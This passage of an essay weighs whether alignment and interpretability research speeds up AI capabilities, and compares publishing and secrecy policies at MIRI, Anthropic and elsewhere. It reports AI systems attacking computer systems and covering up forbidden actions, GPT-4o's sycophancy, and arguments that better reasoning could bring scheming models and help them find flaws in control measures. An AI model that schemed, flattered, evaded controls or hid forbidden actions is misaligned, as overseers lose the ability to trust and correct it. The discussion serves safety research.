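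Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that many interpretability methods make networks worse at their tasks. That is true of methods that constrain a network so that people can read it, but general discoveries about how networks work could still advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of superposition, the way networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough in understanding superposition could let people read a model's computations, and it could also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computing power.

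Two years after Hendrycks's challenge, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025) listed advances that would answer it. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's decisions to find an image classifier that beat the previous best. Research on induction heads led to better designs, H3 and BASED, from a family that processes long texts with less computation than transformers. Work on register tokens, extra inputs where a vision model can store intermediate results, improved vision models. Potts, a Stanford linguist, wanted to defend interpretability from people who call it useless, so he had reason to make the list sound impressive. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, so his list includes improvements that few people would call alignment research.

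Potts could not find a comparable success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used analysis of the model's internals to detect the problem or help fix it. Potts remains optimistic about the long run, but he thinks that by August 2025 interpretability had improved some models and had not yet come close to making AI safe, which is a poor record for a field that people often defend with the ratio argument.

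### Training AI to reason about alignment

If AI research speeds up most where success is easy to score, alignment could fall behind. To correct for this, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest deliberately speeding up progress on the skills that alignment research needs, without raising general capabilities too much. This would apply differential technological development within a single model. AI systems that take over alignment research will have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development, and good at messy conceptual questions, and handing over the work is safer while the systems are less capable in general.

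*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of one of those skills, conceptual reasoning, which it defines as reasoning about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle, where people have to rely on argument. The largest part of the index compares a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, on topics such as philosophy and AI risk, with experts' ratings. Another part checks consistency, so a model loses points if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The rest is made up of decision theory questions, many about dealing with copies of oneself. Random guessing scores 0, and the practical ceiling is about 91. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6.

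A 2026 LessWrong post objected to all such proposals. It argued that current models are bad at AI research partly because they reason poorly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The same weaknesses make them bad at alignment research, so fixing them would speed up both. The post's example is the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves a model's answers. The trick applied almost everywhere and helped to inspire today's reasoning models, though it had looked harmless. Even a technique that improves only a model's philosophy could teach companies how to improve something else.

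The objector also doubted that better reasoning would make the handover possible, because people would still have to trust the system. On this view, alignment is harder to achieve than conceptual skill, which will probably come with general progress anyway. Everyone whose work depends on calendar time would also have less of it, including campaigners for a pause and developers of technology for verifying how countries use computing power.

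Caspar Oesterheld, who helped to build the index, replied that any effect on general capabilities would be small because AI companies already work so hard to improve them. He argued that a few outsiders can add little to the AI research skills that companies train directly, but much more to philosophy, which companies neglect. The objector had doubted that safety researchers could easily improve conceptual reasoning while nobody could easily improve capabilities. Oesterheld compared improving conceptual reasoning to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. Somebody could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at debating ethics in English.

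He also saw an example in his own work, where two older Claude models answering decision theory questions sometimes reasoned that an action was better "because 0>1". He doesn't remember them making errors like that in other contexts. They could do the arithmetic but failed to apply it to decision theory. Teaching them to apply it there would improve their decision theory without improving their arithmetic.

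Oesterheld conceded that new training techniques usually spread from one subject to another, so he would rather produce data, for example by recording philosophers' discussions. He says that when he proposes philosophy datasets to capabilities researchers, they often answer that the material is too far from what customers ask for to help much. This is some evidence that the spillover into capabilities is small, although it comes from conversations rather than an experiment.

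Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 as companies released more capable models, which fits the objector's view that conceptual skill comes with general progress. But Cooper and colleagues also found that some companies' best models on many other benchmarks, including Claude Fable 5, were not their best on conceptual reasoning, so conceptual skill is partly separate from general capability. Neither finding shows whether training a model to reason better about philosophy makes it better at designing AI. To test that, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the philosophy and compare the two versions on AI research. The objector promised to reconsider if people could show a method that improved a narrow skill but didn't work in other areas.

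Oesterheld acknowledges an awkward consequence of his defence. If outsiders add little to the skills that companies are already working hard to improve, their work makes the most difference to neglected skills, some of which are dangerous. His example is finding flaws in the measures people use to control untrusted AI. A model that reasons better about its own situation might also become better at finding those flaws.

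williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, made this the main objection in November. On this account, existing AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, which means working towards hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Strengthening it would bring schemers sooner and leave less time to get useful safety work out of AI that can't yet scheme. The proposal's supporters regard scheming as a much bigger drawback than any effect on timelines, but expect conceptual reasoning to speed up safety more than it speeds up scheming. That is the ratio argument again with scheming in place of capabilities, and it leaves open whether the safety work would be finished before the first capable schemer arrived.

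## Whether to publish alignment research

Alignment researchers could try to avoid shortening timelines by keeping their riskier findings private, since other people can't build on results they don't know about. Soares says little about this in the 2022 essay. He asks agent foundations researchers to keep large advances private, and in a footnote he urges caution on everyone, whether their work is mainstream or unusual. Mainstream work is more likely to shorten timelines, but usually only a little, because somebody else would have had the same idea a few months or years later. Unusual work is less likely to shorten timelines but could shorten them by more, so it can do equal harm on average. For example, a 50% chance of bringing AGI forward by two weeks amounts to a week on average, and a 1% chance of bringing it forward by two years amounts to about the same.

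### Soares on closing interpretability

Soares returned to the subject in April 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He still supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that making its research private would slow its growth. But if the field made enough progress to matter, he expected it to "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and he wanted the research to become private before then.

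Soares would like researchers who keep their work private to share it freely within a network that spans organisations. Members would promise not to use what they learn to push the capabilities frontier. He calls this "research closure". He wrote the same month that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community on these terms, and the promise would hold until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

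Soares presents this as a trade-off that researchers must judge for themselves. Publishing could in principle shorten timelines and still improve the odds of success, though he suspects that it doesn't, and he thinks secrecy about direct capabilities research matters much more. He also considers interpretability some of the best research for large numbers of people to tackle bit by bit, so limiting who can take part would hurt it more than it would hurt agent foundations.

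The advice depends on noticing the danger in time, and Soares offers no test for that. One commenter's best suggestion was to "go dark once it feels like you're really getting somewhere". Researchers may also get little warning from past experience. Another commenter doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, because most advances other than scale seemed to come from trying out network designs. But such trials get more expensive as models grow, which might lead capabilities researchers to look to interpretability for ideas. Another worry was that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest-moving systems may come from teams that like to share and assume alignment will take care of itself.

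A month later, in *Request*, Soares did not ask alignment researchers to stop, though he wrote that some of them make the trade-off in ways he wouldn't. A commenter objected that any reader could claim to be advancing capabilities only as a side effect. Soares had already conceded that some people who just want to do capabilities research will rationalise it as alignment, but he thought enough people pursue capabilities openly to make the request worthwhile.

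### Matching the audience to the risk

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a more detailed policy in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. H3, the network design that drew on research into induction heads, partly prompted their proposal. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people on Twitter were worried about H3, and that this worry led to his discussion with Hobbhahn.

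Hobbhahn and Chan give five reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people combining different approaches, and they can't easily do that without reading each other's work. Newcomers and people without connections can build on published results but may never see a private document. Publications help researchers get jobs and organisations get grants. They also make the field visible to outsiders who might join it. Finally, people check and explain their findings more carefully when strangers will read them, and some of those strangers send useful criticism.

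However, nobody can take a publication back, and most machine-learning researchers who read it will care more about capabilities than alignment. A few results also account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so publishing five minor findings safely is weak evidence that publishing a major one will be safe.

Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to choose an audience by weighing how much a result helps alignment against how much it could help capabilities. They describe four levels of circulation:

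1. A private document or preprint goes to a few people whom the researchers trust to keep it confidential.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment.
3. A paper on a public preprint server counts as research among academics, who usually ignore blog posts.
4. A paper at a leading conference brings the most prestige and probably the widest and most mixed readership.

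Work with high capabilities potential starts at the first level, and work with low potential can go straight to a wide audience. (The levels aren't watertight. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.)

Suppose a team finds another circuit, a group of connected parts in a network that together perform one identifiable task. The finding mostly adds evidence for something researchers already believed, and Hobbhahn and Chan consider the risk of publishing it very low, so the team can submit it to a conference.

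Whether to publish a new probing method is nearly as easy to decide. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity to detect whether some concept is present. Such methods rarely suggest a better way to build networks, so wide publication again seems reasonable. But companies might train their models to pass a published deception test, and the models might still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan want to keep some alignment tests in reserve for this reason. A team could publish its probing method and keep some of its deception tests private.

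A basic insight into how transformers store features should be shared first with the small trusted group, because it could change how people design or train models. Hobbhahn and Chan expect less danger from a sparse coding scheme, which describes a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list, than from an insight that lets people decode overlapping features everywhere in a transformer.

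Their rule is better than a simple choice between publishing and secrecy, but like the ratio argument, it doesn't distinguish help with serial work from other help. It is also hardest to apply where it matters most, because a basic insight may be both the riskiest thing to publish and the most likely to save serial time.

### Who gains more from an open field?

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought most of these considerations were small, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities that publishing should help interpretability far more in relative terms. As a made-up example, if interpretability had 100 researchers and capabilities had 10,000, a paper that saved each field ten researcher-years of work would move interpretability ahead by about five weeks and capabilities by about nine hours. For both fields to advance by the same amount of time, the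 paper would have to save capabilities researchers a hundred times as much work as it saved interpretability researchers.

This assumes that people can divide the saved work among themselves, and Soares doubts they can do that for the most important parts of alignment. Steiner's point about numbers also applies, because few of the 10,000 may be working on anything that leads to AGI.

The commenter added that interpretability had no record of producing real capabilities advances. Chan largely agreed in his comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. As far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models. He still didn't think it was right to publish everything, because so few capabilities advances of any kind last that each harmless case is weak evidence about the risk, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

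An opponent in the first discussion pointed to Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher whose articles many machine-learning courses use, as evidence that interpretability work makes people better at building AI. The opponent and the sceptic discussed a bet on whether good engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability articles among the ten most useful things to read. The sceptic offered even odds that they wouldn't, and the opponent wanted two to one to take the other side, so neither thought it likely. The opponent still guessed that publishing norms as a whole could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%.

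A university teacher in Melbourne argued that an open, respectable interpretability field can draw academics away from capabilities research. Academics who could do either have to publish one or the other for their careers, so those who choose interpretability spend less time on capabilities, even if they work on the more dual-use parts of interpretability.

The commenter 1a3orn thinks Soares underestimates the drawbacks of secrecy because he pictures interpretability as a search for insights. Interpretability is also a technology, and technologies get better through use. Cars, guns and the software libraries behind modern AI improved through thousands of small changes, many prompted by users' complaints. If solving interpretability means having an excellent software package that everybody uses to inspect their models, a closed group will struggle to build it.

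1a3orn accepts that open tools would probably speed up capabilities, but suggests that a world five years from now in which capabilities are six months further along and everyone can look inside their models fairly easily would be better than one with neither the extra progress nor the tools. This holds only if the tools bring the completion of alignment forward by more than six months. That is plausible if a practical craft is good enough, but if alignment depends on a theory that takes 25 years to develop, the tools may not bring it forward at all.

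### Choosing different research

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers. One contributor, who gave only the first name Richard, favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research. Richard suspected that the objections came more from a moral rule against helping to advance AI capabilities than from an estimate of the harm. Richard also thought other issues, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies, were much bigger priorities.

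Nanda cares more about what people choose to study. He thinks that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants the field to admire real understanding of models, and would be sad if people gained status in it by making models perform better. Before publishing, he would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without teaching anyone much about interpretability. But he thinks trying to trace indirect effects leads to paralysis, especially among newcomers, whose first unsupervised project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a capabilities advance. He considers a better understanding of superposition well worth its side effects.

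Stephen Casper agrees that work too risky to publish is often better not done, because other people may misuse or copy it. If someone has to do it, he wants it done by people with no stake in the profits. He thinks publication is especially important for methods that make networks easier to understand but worse at their tasks.

Nanda's and Casper's advice works if safer research is enough to solve alignment. Lucius Bushnaq doubts that it is, because he thinks reliable alignment needs a depth of understanding that would probably also massively improve capabilities. A commenter compared alignment research to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. The commenter expected that people would often learn which insights favoured alignment only years after publishing them. If that is right, researchers who avoid everything too risky to publish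 will miss much of what alignment needs.

Bushnaq therefore wants them to prepare for secrecy now, with confidentiality agreements and vetting, or at least promises that people keep as a matter of honour. Setting this up later would take up time "near the end, when time is even more precious".

James Payor, another participant, thought that researchers were already publishing too much. Payor admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, including its work on induction heads, but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". When someone replied that such work attracts talented people to interpretability, Payor pointed out that it also inspired work like Hyena. Improving capabilities seems easier than understanding them, and far more people have reasons to do it. Payor would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

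Payor had no good answer, particularly for independent researchers, when asked how closure could work beyond a single organisation. One idea was a website where researchers choose who may read their work and readers sign a legal promise not to use it for capabilities without permission.

### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

Soares's own organisation, MIRI, had already tried keeping its research in-house. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, he announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. The research aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", which meant finding concepts that let people think clearly about alignment. He already expected this to be "a serial challenge", because some insights have to wait until others have matured.

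Soares mainly worried that nobody could tell in advance which insights would help capabilities. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound instead of one rounded number. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't make calculations faster, and MIRI would want to spread insights like that as widely as possible. Others might resemble probability theory, which doesn't by itself let a computer recognise a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Finding out where an insight leads could take years, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

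MIRI also had a psychological reason for the policy. Its researchers, Soares included, found themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported that they could think more freely on retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them have an idea first and judge its dangers later. In the discussion of Soares's 2022 essay, 307th similarly advised students to try out capabilities ideas, because that is how people learn, but not to publish anything that turns out to be worrying. Another participant agreed but noted that this is harder in a job where promotion depends on publishing.

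Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, and researchers elsewhere would miss out on its insights. He still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research overall. His prediction is more plausible for serial work than for interpretability, because serial work gains less from extra people.

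Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's move was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the usual methods of training neural networks. He and Yudkowsky gave up on the project as their main effort partly because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research also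 remained private by default, though it published some, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents. By early 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

This is weak evidence against secrecy, since ambitious research often fails and nobody ran an open version of the project for comparison. But the predicted speed-up wasn't enough, and outsiders had little chance to find a flaw in work they couldn't read. The benefits are even harder to check, because only people inside MIRI would know if the policy kept an important capabilities insight from spreading.

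### Anthropic's current practice

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post called Anthropic the biggest publisher of interpretability research in 2023, and Anthropic still publishes a lot of it. At the start of December 2026, its *Research* page listed 35 posts on interpretability and 50 on alignment.

The company also discusses its plans in public. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components. It still does some basic science, but now focuses more on research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey justifies the change by its usefulness for safety and by new research opportunities, but it also moves the team towards detection, which Hobbhahn and Chan consider safer to publish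 than basic insights.

The team also has a new reason to publish. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey sees a growing need to explain publicly what caused these incidents.

A count of posts doesn't measure how much research a company withholds. Withholding results also isn't the closure Soares proposes if the company's own capabilities researchers can still use those results. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter noted that Anthropic had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities, and guessed that its interpretability team felt pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company. Another thought the team probably chose its research almost entirely on its own, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture.

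Amodei (2026) has since announced, in November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The rule limits the use of new models, but it doesn't restrict what anyone publishes or how they use the findings of alignment research. It is also far weaker than the promise Soares wants from his network, because it delays each model's contribution to capabilities research by only two weeks.
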